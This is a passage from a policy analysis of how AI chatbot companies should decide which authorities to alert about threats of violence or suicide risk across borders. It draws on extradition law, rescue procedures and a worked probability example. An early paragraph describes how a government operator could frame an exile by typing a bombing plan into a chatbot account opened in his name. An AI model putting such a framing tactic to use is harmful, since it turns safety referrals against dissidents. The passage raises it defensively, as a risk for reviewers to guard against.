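Many of the tactics relied on deceiving companies. The operators claimed to have provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They backed some false complaints about another account with AI-generated screenshots. They also forged papers from an American county court to try to get a platform to remove content, but did not complete the attempt. One team reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law.

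Most of this comes from the user's own reports to superiors, which may be exaggerated. OpenAI could not confirm all of it, but found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a website had published dissidents' personal information, as the user had described. The operators' ordinary propaganda was much less successful. Of more than 50,000 posts, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

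The same methods would work for getting a dissident reported to the police through a chatbot, though OpenAI does not describe anyone doing this. An operator could open an account in an exile's name, type a detailed plan for a bombing and wait for the company to refer it to the police. Armed officers in the country where he had taken refuge might then raid his home. Even if they quickly realised the threat was false, a record of it could hurt his asylum claim. When a suspected user is a known critic of a government, reviewers should therefore check with particular care that the account is really his.

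Governments have also recruited people inside companies. OpenAI cites the US Justice Department's 2023 accusation that Chinese officers had recruited a security engineer at a Western communications company. In 2022, a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors charged another Twitter employee with looking up thousands of users' accounts for the Saudis, but he had already left for Saudi Arabia. Such agents would want an AI company's referral files, which contain the private conversations, names and locations of people the company considers dangerous, so only the staff handling a case should be able to open its file.

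Governments can pursue people abroad through INTERPOL by requesting a *red notice*, which asks police around the world to find someone and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. INTERPOL's constitution bars it from political cases, but a government can describe a critic as an ordinary criminal.

Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer from Bahrain, had refugee status in Australia. Bahrain wanted him for vandalising a police station, which he denied. When he flew to Bangkok in November 2018, Thai police arrested him on an INTERPOL red notice. INTERPOL soon cancelled the notice, because its rules do not let a country use red notices against refugees who have fled that country. Thailand still held him until February 2019.

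Australian police had told Thailand that al-Araibi was on his way. Australia, a democracy that was protecting him, thus helped to endanger him, apparently because one part of its government did not know what another part knew. An AI company that reports a user to the FBI or the Australian police should tell them if he seems to be a refugee and ask them not to contact the country he fled. It also should not treat a red notice as proof that a user is dangerous.

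### What extradition law can offer

States have long had to decide when to help another government that might treat someone unjustly. Most of their safeguards cover extradition, in which one state hands a suspect over to another, and some also apply when states share evidence.

Dual criminality lets a state without a blasphemy law refuse a request about someone accused of blasphemy. But a company has to look at what the person did, because the name of the offence can be misleading. Many democracies punish people who leak state secrets, for example, though far fewer would imprison a journalist for describing the government's instructions to the press.

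A reviewer could ask whether the company would report the same plan if the user lived in the company's own country. This comparison works only if the reviewer considers the planned act rather than the message. Murder would be a crime in both countries even if typing a threat to a chatbot is not, and the intended victim needs protection either way.

The *political-offence exception* lets a state refuse to extradite people for crimes such as treason or sedition. It protects opponents of a government, including those who would be unlikely to get a fair trial. Many treaties exclude murder and terrorism from the exception, and an AI company should too. A man planning to shoot a dictator's minister may have a political motive, but the minister and his driver could still die. Courts can spend months deciding whether an offence is political, and a reviewer may have only an hour. Many treaties also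 let a state refuse extradition when the real purpose is to punish someone for his religion, ethnicity or opinions, which can protect people facing invented charges.

States deal with the risk of the death penalty by seeking assurances against it before they extradite someone. In 1989, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not send Jens Soering, a German wanted for two murders, to Virginia, where he might spend years on death row. Britain extradited him only after the United States promised that Virginia would not try him on a capital charge.

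A later British case is more relevant to AI companies because it concerned sharing information. In 2018, Britain agreed to give the United States evidence about two suspected members of an Islamic State group that had murdered hostages, without asking for a promise that they would not be executed. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled that this breached data-protection law. The United States then made the promise, and Britain supplied the evidence.

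An AI company could ask for the same promise but would be unlikely to get a useful answer. The officer who takes the call usually can't bind a prosecutor or a judge. Britain could keep Soering in prison until it was satisfied, and the United States had reason to keep its word because it would want British help again. A company has little such influence, and it can't take back a report if the police break their promise.

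The UN Convention against Torture bars states from sending anyone, even a murderer, to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing the person would be in danger of torture. The rule covers sending people, not information, and a chatbot user is often already in the country whose police might torture them.

The rule works for extradition partly because a state that refuses to hand someone over can usually keep him from hurting people, by putting him on trial itself or watching him. If an AI company refuses to report a man who is about to kill his wife, he stays free and she stays in danger. The other safeguards have the same problem, because a company that wrongly refuses to report a plan may let someone die, while a state that wrongly refuses to extradite someone may let a past crime go unpunished. An AI company should therefore use these safeguards to decide what to send and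 to whom, and be slower than a state to decide to send nothing.

### Alternatives to a local report

If alerting the local police seems dangerous, the company has several other options.

| Option | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the potential victim | The company can find the victim, who has somewhere to go | The victim may not believe it, and the attacker may see the message |
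| Tell only the victim's country | The user and the victim are in different countries | Nobody stops the user before he travels |
| Tell a third country or a non-governmental organisation | It has trusted contacts near the victim | It can't send police, and passing the message on takes time |
| Withhold the user's identity | The police can protect a known place or person without it | The police may still identify him, or may be unable to find an attacker they need to stop |
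| Make no report | The threat is weak and a report would probably lead to serious abuse | If the company is wrong about the threat, the victim gets no help |

In the Berlin example, the company should normally tell only the German police, who can protect the woman without alerting anyone in the country she fled. It should also ask them to keep her location secret. The brother's local police could perhaps stop him from boarding a plane, but alerting them is probably not worth the risk of revealing where she lives.

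The choice is much harder when the same law endangers both people. Suppose a man in Kampala writes that he will kill his boyfriend tonight, and the context makes the threat credible. Only Ugandan police can reach the flat, but they may arrest both men for their relationship.

Warning the boyfriend directly would be better if the company could find him. The Stored Communications Act may stop an American company from describing the conversation to him, but the company could ask the FBI to warn him. A 2015 directive required American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners abroad, when the agencies learned of a credible and specific threat to kill them. But a warning sent through the American government may well arrive too late.

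A local group that helps gay Ugandans might be able to reach the boyfriend within an hour and offer him somewhere to sleep. But the Act would also generally prevent an American company from giving the group the conversation, and the company would have to trust the group with information that could put both men in prison. The company should find such groups before it needs them, ask what help they can give, and set up a secure way to contact them.

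If neither route can work in time, the company could give the police only the address, the attacker's name and the fact that he has threatened to kill a man there tonight. It should leave out the relationship to reduce the danger, though the police may still guess it when they arrive. If the company is confident that the attacker means it, this call is probably better than doing nothing, because the attack would kill the boyfriend, whereas he might survive prison. If the threat is vague, the company should not call the police. The boyfriend might prefer to face the threat without the police, and the company should follow his wishes if it can learn them safely.

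Withholding a user's name may not keep the user anonymous. Yahoo did not know Shi's name, but its records still led to his newspaper's office. Even a remark about a user's job can identify them. Anonymous reports work best when they concern a place. If a company tells the police that someone may attack a particular church on Sunday, the police can guard it without knowing who the user is.

The law may also remove some of these options. For example, a company that must report under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act can't withhold the user's name just because it distrusts the police in the member state concerned. When the company has a choice and decides not to report, a senior manager should record why, and reviewers should reassess the case if the user writes anything new.

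### Should some countries be excluded?

A company could make these decisions much simpler by keeping a list of governments it will never alert. Reviewers would not have to judge a foreign police force during an emergency, and the company would treat similar cases alike. Publishing the list would also make it harder for a government to press for an exception.

But people in the excluded countries also need protection from murder. A woman in Tehran whose husband has bought a knife and chosen a day to kill her is in as much danger as a woman in the same situation in Toronto, and only Iranian police can reach her quickly. If the company excludes Iran because the state abuses its citizens, she will have even less protection.

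The list could also become very long if it included every country that still has the death penalty. Those countries, including China, India, the United States, Indonesia and Japan, contain more than half of the world's people. A company that refused to alert any of them could not report a planned school shooting in Texas.

A second objection is that private companies have no right to rank governments. Nobody elected them, and a company might leave a government off the list because it wanted to sell its products there, or add one that had fined it. Even the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which specialises in conflicts between local law and its principles, does not tell its members which countries to enter or leave. *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* argues that there is no "one size fits all" approach and that companies should assess each service in each country.

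This is a good objection to a general ranking, but it doesn't excuse a company from considering the consequences of a particular report. Sending the report is also a decision, and the company is responsible for harm it could easily have foreseen. Its judgement will be more legitimate if it publishes its criteria and relies on court decisions, UN findings and advice from people who know the country.

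A list of bad governments also implies that the others are safe. GNI points out that advanced democracies also pass laws that conflict with human rights. In the 1960s, the FBI secretly recorded Martin Luther King Jr. and sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Australian police helped Indonesia catch people it later executed. A company that checks only its reports to authoritarian states would have missed the danger in both cases.

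Assessing each case separately deals better with all three objections. The company can report the husband in Tehran to the ordinary police and say nothing about a student in the same city who writes "death to the dictator". It doesn't have to give Iran an overall grade, and it can ask the same things about a report to the FBI:

- Whom could this report hurt, and how badly?
- Can these authorities protect the victim in time?
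- Could someone safer do it instead?
- What is the least they need to know?

The main weakness of this approach is that a reviewer may have only minutes to answer these questions about a country he has never visited. He may trust police in rich countries too much and police in poor ones too little. Two reviewers may also reach opposite decisions about the same threat.

Companies can reduce these problems by writing notes on each country in advance. Under the notes for Uganda, reviewers would leave anything about sexuality out of a report and call a named manager before contacting the police. The notes for China would distinguish the local police, who might stop a domestic murder, from the State Security Bureau. If managers always refused to report in some countries, the notes could become an unofficial list of excluded countries, so companies should track how often they decide not to report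 in each country.

The company should also find out what happened in the cases it did report. The police may not say, particularly if they have mistreated someone, but local lawyers or human-rights groups may know. If those lawyers or groups say that officers beat the suspect or arrested the victim, the company should update its notes before the next case.

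## Where should a user at risk of suicide be directed?

When a user writes that he is going to kill himself, he is usually the person in danger, so the company can offer him help without telling anyone else. A counsellor, a doctor or a friend can often do more for him than a police officer. The police may take him to hospital by force, and in some countries they can charge him with a crime.

There are also far more of these cases than threats to others. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, that is:

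900,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,350,000 people a week

OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter, or about 15 a week. If it alerted the authorities about one in a thousand of these people, it would send 1,350 reports a week, nearly 90 times as many.

### What the companies do now

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. The company's April 2026 account of referrals still covers only harm to others.

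OpenAI may make an exception for minors. According to Fox News' *ChatGPT may alert police on suicidal teens*, Altman called it "very reasonable" to contact the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company can't reach the parents. Fox presented this as a coming change, but OpenAI's April 2026 post mentions only alerts to parents.

Cheon and colleagues found that the other five companies' policies do not rule out sending self-harm cases to the police. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote that they knew of no company that sends such cases to the police. The companies seem to have kept the option without using it, though neither group of researchers could see the companies' internal practice.

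| Company | Response to self-harm, February 2026 | Do its documents exclude police referral for self-harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supportive reply, calming exercises and a crisis line | Yes, in the August 2025 statement |
| Anthropic | Software detects the risk and shows a crisis banner | No |
| Google | Crisis resources, without continuing the conversation | No |
| Meta | Tools that let developers using its Llama models block replies or add banners | No |
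| xAI | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | No |
| Microsoft | Not reviewed | No |
| DeepSeek | No mention in its terms of use | Not reviewed |

The first two columns come from Saltz and Leibowicz, and the last from Cheon and colleagues' October 2026 survey.

Showing a phone number and ending the conversation may be poor care. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the *warm handoff*, in which a clinician personally connects a patient to the next service. In research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals. A chatbot can't fully replicate this, but it could keep talking while the user decides whether to call, and help them work out what to say.

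### Choosing a helpline

Helplines often have short numbers that, like emergency numbers, work only within one country. Dialing 113 reaches a suicide-prevention line in the Netherlands but the ambulance service in Norway. An American who dials 988, the US crisis line, from Bangkok probably won't reach it.

In August 2025, ChatGPT referred users in the United States to the 988 crisis line, users in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, a listening charity, and everyone else to findahelpline.com, an international directory. OpenAI had begun adding local services elsewhere in Europe. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised helplines specific to a user's country or region "when a user's location is known".

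The user is usually the best source for his own location, since he has less reason to lie about it than someone planning an attack. If he hasn't said where he is, the company can use his IP address. But even if that gave the wrong country only 1% of the time, it would be wrong for 13,500 of 1.35 million people a week. The chatbot can reduce the harm from these errors by naming the country beside the helpline number and asking the user to correct it if it's wrong.

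A teenager in Kenya whose counselling app runs on an Irish server might get an Irish helpline number unless the app's deployer passes on the user's country or chooses the helpline.

The service then has to look up a helpline in a directory. For each helpline, the directory should list:

- the countries or regions from which people can reach it;
- its languages and opening hours;
- whether it takes calls, texts or online chats;
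- whether it may send the police without the caller's consent;
- when someone last tested the number.

Helplines in a user's language may be based in another country. A Brazilian student in Berlin may want to speak Portuguese, but a helpline in São Paulo may not accept calls from Germany, and its staff may not know how to send an ambulance there. The chatbot could offer an online service in Portuguese along with the German emergency number. It should also check that any helpline it suggests is open at the time.

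Callers may also want to know whether a helpline might contact the police. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some hotlines do so when the danger seems imminent, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary psychiatric detention. A chatbot that promises complete confidentiality on a helpline's behalf could therefore mislead someone about the risk that worries them most.

If the user's location is unknown, the chatbot should ask for the country and link to the international directory in the same message. One reply that Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce lists numbers for the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, then more American services, and puts the international directory last. A user in Lagos would have to read past several numbers that probably don't work there, at a time when reading anything may be hard.

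### Do chatbots reliably offer a helpline?

The most recent large test is discouraging, although it didn't measure whether numbers worked in different countries. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. Clinical experts had judged that 201 of the prompts called for crisis resources. Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, gives the results:

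| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the user to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gives any medical resource | 77% | 74% |

A reply without a hotline wasn't necessarily wrong, since advice to see a therapist may be enough for a teenager with an eating disorder. But someone who intends to attempt suicide that night needs a service that will respond immediately. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it controls its own findings.

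OpenAI disputes the test's results on parental alerts, but this doesn't affect the hotline figures. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts and received no parental alerts within an hour. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

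Long conversations are another weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. In a more recent evaluation, OpenAI found that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. However, an otherwise safe response can still give an American number to someone in Lagos.

In a fair test, testers would open accounts in perhaps thirty countries, write in local languages as well as English, and call every number the chatbot gave. They should also test it with a VPN and while roaming. They would not need access to the companies' systems.

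### A person the user has chosen

A friend may already know the user's address, so the company would not have to find it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a trusted contact must accept the user's invitation within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Staff aim to review the case in under an hour, and OpenAI then sends the contact a short message asking them to check in.

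This works well across borders. A woman in Manila whose brother works in Dubai may know his flatmate's number and which hospital is nearest. She can call her brother first, and he is more likely to answer her than a stranger.

But an hour is too long if he has already taken an overdose, and the system does nothing for people who haven't set it up. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis. Companies should therefore offer it when users open an account.

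Alerting parents is riskier, because the teenager doesn't choose them as contacts. Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents when teenagers repeatedly search for suicide or self-harm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Most parents would want to know and would help. But if a boy is suicidal because his father beats him, alerting the father could make things worse.

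### Where attempting suicide is a crime

In 2023, the World Health Organization counted at least 23 countries where attempting suicide was a crime. Kenya's High Court struck down that country's law in January 2025, so the number may have fallen since. Most countries have no such law, but a company with users worldwide will have some users in countries that do.

Section 309 of Bangladesh's Penal Code, for example, allows up to a year in prison for attempting suicide. Suppose a woman in Dhaka tells a chatbot that she has taken an overdose because she wants to die. If the company sends her messages to the police, it gives them her location and written evidence that she took the pills deliberately. The police could take her to hospital and then charge her.

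If a user in Bangladesh has taken an overdose, the chatbot should first urge her to get to a hospital or call someone nearby. If she stops replying, the company should still try to get an ambulance to her, because the risk of death outweighs the risk of prosecution for attempted suicide. It should tell the medical staff what she took and when, since that affects her treatment, but leave out her messages about why she took it. Doctors may still guess that she attempted suicide, and the police may come anyway, since they run the country's emergency number, 999.

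Alerting the police would be very hard to justify when a user in the same country has suicidal thoughts but hasn't acted on them. A confidential helpline or a health service can offer help without the same danger of arrest. Before listing local services, the company should check whether they have to report callers.

### Should the company call for help during an attempt?

An overdose can leave someone unable to call for help, even if he has changed his mind. If nobody else knows, a company that does nothing may be leaving him to die. His privacy is a weak reason not to alert anyone when getting help a few minutes sooner could save his life.

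A chatbot conversation can contain information about a user that nobody else knows. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. NPR reports that her parents, closest friend and human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Her mother, Laura Reiley, learned this from nearly 1,800 pages of Sophie's conversations with ChatGPT.

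Reiley argues that a human therapist in ChatGPT's place might have had her daughter, Sophie, admitted to hospital. But according to Futurism's *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI's AI Therapist*, she also suggests that Sophie may have hidden her darkest thoughts from her actual therapist because she feared being admitted. If ChatGPT had been able to send someone to her door, Sophie might have hidden those thoughts from it too.

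Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fear of coercive intervention can lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. That research doesn't show how many chatbot users would do the same, but even a small share of 1.35 million people is a large number. Users who hid their suicidal thoughts would also miss the chatbot's suggestions to call a helpline or tell a friend.

The risk of false alarms is another reason for restraint. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide-prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. This is a strong reason not to send police to everyone whom software labels high risk. But his estimate concerns deaths over years rather than attempts within the hour, so it isn't a reason to avoid calling an ambulance for someone who says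 he has just taken pills.

A visit can do harm even when the company is right about the danger. People who had been suicidal and others in the field told Saltz and Leibowicz that forced rescue can be especially dangerous for minorities who face more violence from the police. Someone who expected a nurse may panic when armed officers arrive.

These objections justify OpenAI's general rule against referring self-harm cases to the police, but they don't justify an absolute ban on calling for help. A company should call if a reviewer believes an attempt has begun or is about to begin, and the user can't or won't call. It should ask for an ambulance or, where one exists, a mental health team. It should also tell users about this exception in advance.

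heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* argues that OpenAI could alert the police near a user only if he shared his location. That is too strict for choosing a country, but an ambulance crew does need the exact address. The chatbot should ask for it, and for permission to pass it on, while the user can still answer. His consent would also let an American company describe the conversation to a foreign ambulance service, which the Stored Communications Act might otherwise forbid.

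### What happens after a welfare check?

A *welfare check* is a visit by police or other responders to see whether someone is safe. There is very little published evidence on what happens after a technology company prompts one.

Facebook is the best-known precedent. It began using software to look for suicidal posts in 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. The figure shows that a company can help responders reach people on a large scale. It does not show how many of those people were in danger, or how many the responders took to hospital against their will. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 legal study that warned of confrontations with the police and unnecessary hospitalisation.

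Chatbot companies have even less to report. If none of them refers self-harm cases to the police, there are no such checks to study, and OpenAI's referral figures for violence can't substitute for data on them.

Even good records would be hard to interpret. Companies would presumably request checks for the users who seemed to be in the most danger, so those users might later die at a higher rate than other users even if the checks helped. Researchers would need to compare people at similar risk who did and didn't receive a visit, and follow both groups for months.

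A company that starts calling ambulances could at least publish how many calls it made in each country and how often responders found the person. It should also find out how many people needed treatment and how many faced force, detention or criminal charges. The company could ask users who return to the chatbot whether the visit helped and whether they would confide in the chatbot again.

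## How should the choice be made when the facts are uncertain?

A reviewer may decide that a threat against someone is serious before the company is sure where the user and the victim are. Looking for more evidence leaves the police less time to act, so the company needs a way to choose whom to alert while the facts are incomplete.

### Five rules for choosing a recipient

| Rule | When it works best | How it fails |
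|---|---|---|
| Tell the home authority | The company knows little about where anyone is, or the law bars it from sending the conversation abroad | The extra step costs time, and the home authority may put domestic cases first |
| Tell the user's country | The user hasn't identified a victim, or has victims in several countries | A VPN or a trip abroad points to the wrong police, or the right police mistreat him |
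| Tell the victim's country | The user has identified a victim or a place | The attacker stays free and may choose someone else |
| Tell every country concerned | The attack is hours away and the company trusts all the authorities | More officials read a private accusation, and each force may assume that another is acting |
| Tell a relay body | The company is small and the attack is days away | No international body does this for threats of violence, and one would add delay |

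The Brazilian farmer's case shows how a report through the home authority can work. According to Correio Braziliense's *Pai usou IA para planejar morte do filho de 8 anos* (2026), the state police received the FBI's information on 16 June and arrested the man on 19 June, a day before the date he had given for killing his son. Gazeta News' *Alerta enviado após conversas no ChatGPT ajuda a impedir plano de pai* (2026) reports that before the arrest, the police identified him, confirmed that he had a son and asked a court for warrants. A reviewer in San Francisco would have struggled to confirm that the boy existed. The man admits writing the messages but denies that he meant to act on them.

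One day is a narrow margin, and the three days between report and arrest do not include the time the case spent with OpenAI and the FBI. If the man had named 17 June, the same route might well have been too slow. Alerting Brazil directly could have saved time, though American law would probably have stopped OpenAI from sharing his messages.

When the user has identified the victim, the victim's country is usually the best place to start. Search-and-rescue services divide their work similarly. In *Operational Realities of Global Search and Rescue*, Eddy describes each state as ultimately accountable for managing alerts within its own borders.

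### A worked example

Suppose a company has used the IP address and the conversation to estimate where the user and the victim are. All the numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| The user is in country A | 0.80 |
| The victim is in country B | 0.95 |
| A direct report to the right country reaches someone able to act in time | 0.90 |
| A report through the home authority reaches someone able to act in time | 0.60 |

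The example also assumes that a report to the wrong country achieves nothing, and that either country can stop the attack alone.

| Who receives the report | Calculation | Chance of timely action |
|---|---|---|
| Home authority | Assumed | 0.60 |
| A | 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.855 |
| B and the home authority | 1 − (0.145 × 0.40) | About 0.94 |
| A and B | 1 − (0.28 × 0.145) | About 0.96 |

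Telling B is better than telling A only because the company is more certain of the victim's country than of the user's. If it had been 95% sure of the user's country and 80% sure of the victim's, telling A would have been better.

A direct report to one country is better than the home authority's relay as long as the company is at least two-thirds sure of the country:

0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67

Below that, the relay is more likely to succeed, provided the home authority can work out the location itself. The 0.90 figure is also too high for some urgent cases. According to EENA's *Exchange of best practices calling PSAPs from abroad*, members of the public abroad cannot ring emergency call centres in Belgium or Bulgaria directly. If a direct report to B had only a 0.60 chance of reaching someone in time, telling B alone would have a 0.57 chance of success, slightly lower than the relay's.

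The 0.96 for telling both countries is right only if the two reports succeed or fail independently, and they may not. The same false story could have misled the company about both locations. A reviewer might read the flag too late for either force to act, or write such a vague report that both dismiss it. Each force might also leave the case to the other. At worst, A succeeds only when B would have succeeded anyway, so telling both is no better than telling B alone.

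Suppose the reviewer is too late for anyone to act 5% of the time, and the separate chances of 0.72 and 0.855 already allow for this. Alerting both countries then has about a 0.93 chance of success.

The figure could instead be higher if the two police forces cooperate. Police in A might find the victim's address on the user's phone and pass it to police in B. The company can make cooperation more likely by telling each force that it has alerted the other and whom to contact there.

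### If the user's country might mistreat him

Now suppose the police in A might beat the user or jail him without a fair trial. Telling A as well as B raises the chance of timely action from 0.855 to 0.959, a gain of about 0.104. The company has to compare that gain with the danger to the user. The comparison requires two more invented numbers, a 0.05 probability that the threat is real and a 0.02 probability that a report to A leads to mistreatment.

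If *H* is the harm of the attack and *M* is the harm of the mistreatment, telling A is worthwhile when:

0.05 × 0.104 × *H* > 0.02 × *M*

*H* / *M* > 3.8

Telling A would be justified only if the attack were at least 3.8 times as bad as the mistreatment of a harmless user. In 1,000 cases like this one, 50 of the threats would be real. Telling A would bring timely action in about five cases where telling B would have failed, but 20 users would be mistreated. If the police mistreated harmless users as often as dangerous ones, 19 of those 20 would be harmless, or about 3.8 for each additional timely response.

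A murder is surely more than 3.8 times as bad as a night in a cell, but it may not be 3.8 times as bad as torture or execution. If those are the risk, the company should tell only B.

| Changed assumption, with the others as before | How many times as bad the attack must be |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.8 |
| The threat is real with probability 0.50 | 0.4 |
| The threat is real with probability 0.01 | 19 |
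| Mistreatment follows with probability 0.10 | 19 |
| The user is in A with probability 0.40 | 7.7 |
| The victim is in B with probability 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Both reports fail together 5% of the time | 5.6 |
| Timely action stops only half of attacks | 7.7 |
| B has found the victim, leaving a 2% chance that it fails | 28 |
| Only A can act | 0.6 |

The choice depends heavily on the probability that the threat is real, which human review can change. If the reviewer finds that the user has bought a gun and followed the victim home, the probability might rise from 5% to 50%, and telling A would then be worthwhile even if the mistreatment were twice as bad as the attack.

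A 5% threat might not be worth reporting to anyone. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) supports raising an alarm before any harm occurs when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. A chatbot threat often meets the last condition, because the company sees the plan and the police can see the victim, but a 5% threat hardly meets the second.

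Once police in B confirm that they have found the victim and moved her somewhere safe, a report to A adds very little protection. If the attack is days away, the company should alert B first and wait for a reply before deciding whether to alert A. If the user and the victim are both in A, as in the example of the two men in Kampala, B can't help and the case for alerting A is much stronger.

The calculation leaves out the harm that an ordinary police visit can do. In April 2026 the FBI alerted France to a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a weapon and written about killing an intelligence agent. The Insider's *В Страсбурге арестовали и отправили в психбольницу мужчину, спрашивавшего ChatGPT*, which relies on Le Parisien, reports that an elite police unit arrested him and that he was soon in a psychiatric hospital. He will face no charges, because he had done nothing beyond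 talking to the chatbot. He already had mental health problems, so the hospital may have helped him. Still, a company should include some harm to the user in its calculation even when it trusts the police.

A deeper objection to comparing harms this way is that a large enough benefit to victims would justify exposing harmless users to torture. Someone who thinks a company must never knowingly do that will refuse to tell A, whatever the numbers are. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but a reviewer can use it to decide which facts to check first.

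### What rescue services do when they can't locate someone

Search and rescue has the closest published procedure for an uncertain location. Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system that Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1979, picks up signals from distress beacons carried by ships, aircraft and individual travellers. Its *Handbook on Distress Alert Messages for Rescue Coordination Centres* (2023) explains how the system's control centres pass these signals to the right country.

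A control centre sends the information it has without waiting for more. If it has no location, it alerts the country where the beacon is registered, because rescuers there may be able to look up the owner and call the emergency contacts. Sometimes a satellite pass produces two possible positions, only one of which is correct. In the handbook's example, one is in Fiji's rescue area and the other is in New Zealand's, so the control centre sends both positions to both countries.

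The centre treats a position as confirmed only when two independent sources agree to within 20 kilometres. Two satellite-navigation positions from the same beacon don't count, because they come from the same receiver. An AI company should be equally cautious about treating a phone number and a billing address as independent when a user typed both into the same sign-up form. Once the centre confirms that the beacon is in New Zealand, it also tells Fiji, so that rescuers there know the beacon is outside their area.

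The *RCC Message Manual* (2023) from NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, assigns unregistered American distress beacons to default rescue centres by beacon type. An AI company also needs a default recipient for its alerts, and the obvious choice is the authority in its home country.

A company shouldn't copy all of this, because filing a police report, unlike activating a distress beacon, means accusing someone. Cospas-Sarsat itself is more careful with ship security alerts, which crews can send during an attack such as piracy. It sends them only to the authority in the country where the ship is registered, regardless of the ship's location.

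If two countries are about equally likely and the attack is imminent, a company should alert both, provided both are safe. If it has a day or two, it can send the full report to the likelier country and ask the other only to check a name or an address.

### An order of decisions

OpenAI's April 2026 post mentions contacting people who are "best positioned to help". A reviewer needs something more specific, and could take the decisions in this order:

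1. Decide how soon someone has to act. If an attack may be hours away, telephone first and finish the other checks during or after the call.
2. Find the victim's country, and the town if possible.
3. Find the user's country, and note how old and how independent the clues are.
4. Check which reports the law requires, and what it forbids the company to send.
5. Consider whether each recipient might harm the user or the victim.
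6. Choose the least information that each recipient needs.
7. Get confirmation from a person who accepts the case.
8. If the country or the facts were wrong, correct the report with everyone who received it.

The victim's location comes before the user's because police can protect the victim without finding the user. What the law requires or allows comes before whether an authority is safe to inform, because the company can't use a safe authority that it can't lawfully inform, and because a legal duty to report may leave the company free to decide only what else to include in the report.

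In the most urgent cases, a company shouldn't need any calculation. *Designing escalation criteria* points out that the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. A company could likewise require an immediate call whenever a reviewer believes that a user has a weapon, has identified a victim and intends to attack within hours.

Suppose the man in Marseille who has paid for a killing in São Paulo is a customer of a chatbot company in Dublin. It is Tuesday, and the killing is planned for Thursday. The company has time to write to investigators, but it should also phone them. It should contact Brazil first because the victim is there. European law probably requires a report to France as well, and data-protection law probably allows one to Brazil. If the company has no reason to expect mistreatment in either country, it can tell both. The Brazilian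 authorities need the partner's name, the date and anything the man wrote about the killer. The French authorities need the man's account details and the messages about the payment.

The company should get an officer's name and a case number, since an automatic reply is not confirmation. It should also ask whether the force will act or pass the case on, and decide how long to wait for an answer before trying someone else. If it waited a tenth of the time left before an attack, for example, it would wait about five hours for an answer about Thursday's killing but only half an hour for one about an attack five hours away.

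On a live call, one side can hand over the case and the other can confirm receipt at once. For the driver who fell ill in a British car park, the Czech call centre set up a three-way call with him and the British centre, according to CEPT's *ECC Newsletter May 2023* (2023). An American company could ask the FBI to join a call with police abroad. The FBI agent could describe the user's conversation to the foreign officer, which the company may not be allowed to do, and the company would hear whether the officer had understood.

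Even an incomplete report can save someone. The newsletter describes another truck driver who was so confused after a stroke that he didn't know which country he was in. He contacted his wife in Romania, and the emergency service there used the European directory to get help to him. A company that knows only some of the facts should likewise report them and add the rest later.

Corrections are harder for police reports than for distress beacons, because officers may already have searched a home or arrested someone. In the worked example, one in five reports sent to A would go to the wrong country. The company should phone the officer who took the case, withdraw what was wrong and ask the force to delete data it no longer needs, although the force can refuse. The industry has a precedent for follow-up reports, since OpenAI already sends supplemental reports about child abuse to NCMEC.

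A correction can also reveal too much. Cospas-Sarsat can safely tell Fiji that a beacon is in New Zealand. But if a company wrongly told country A that a political exile was there, it should correct the error by saying only that he isn't there.

### Who should decide and keep the record?

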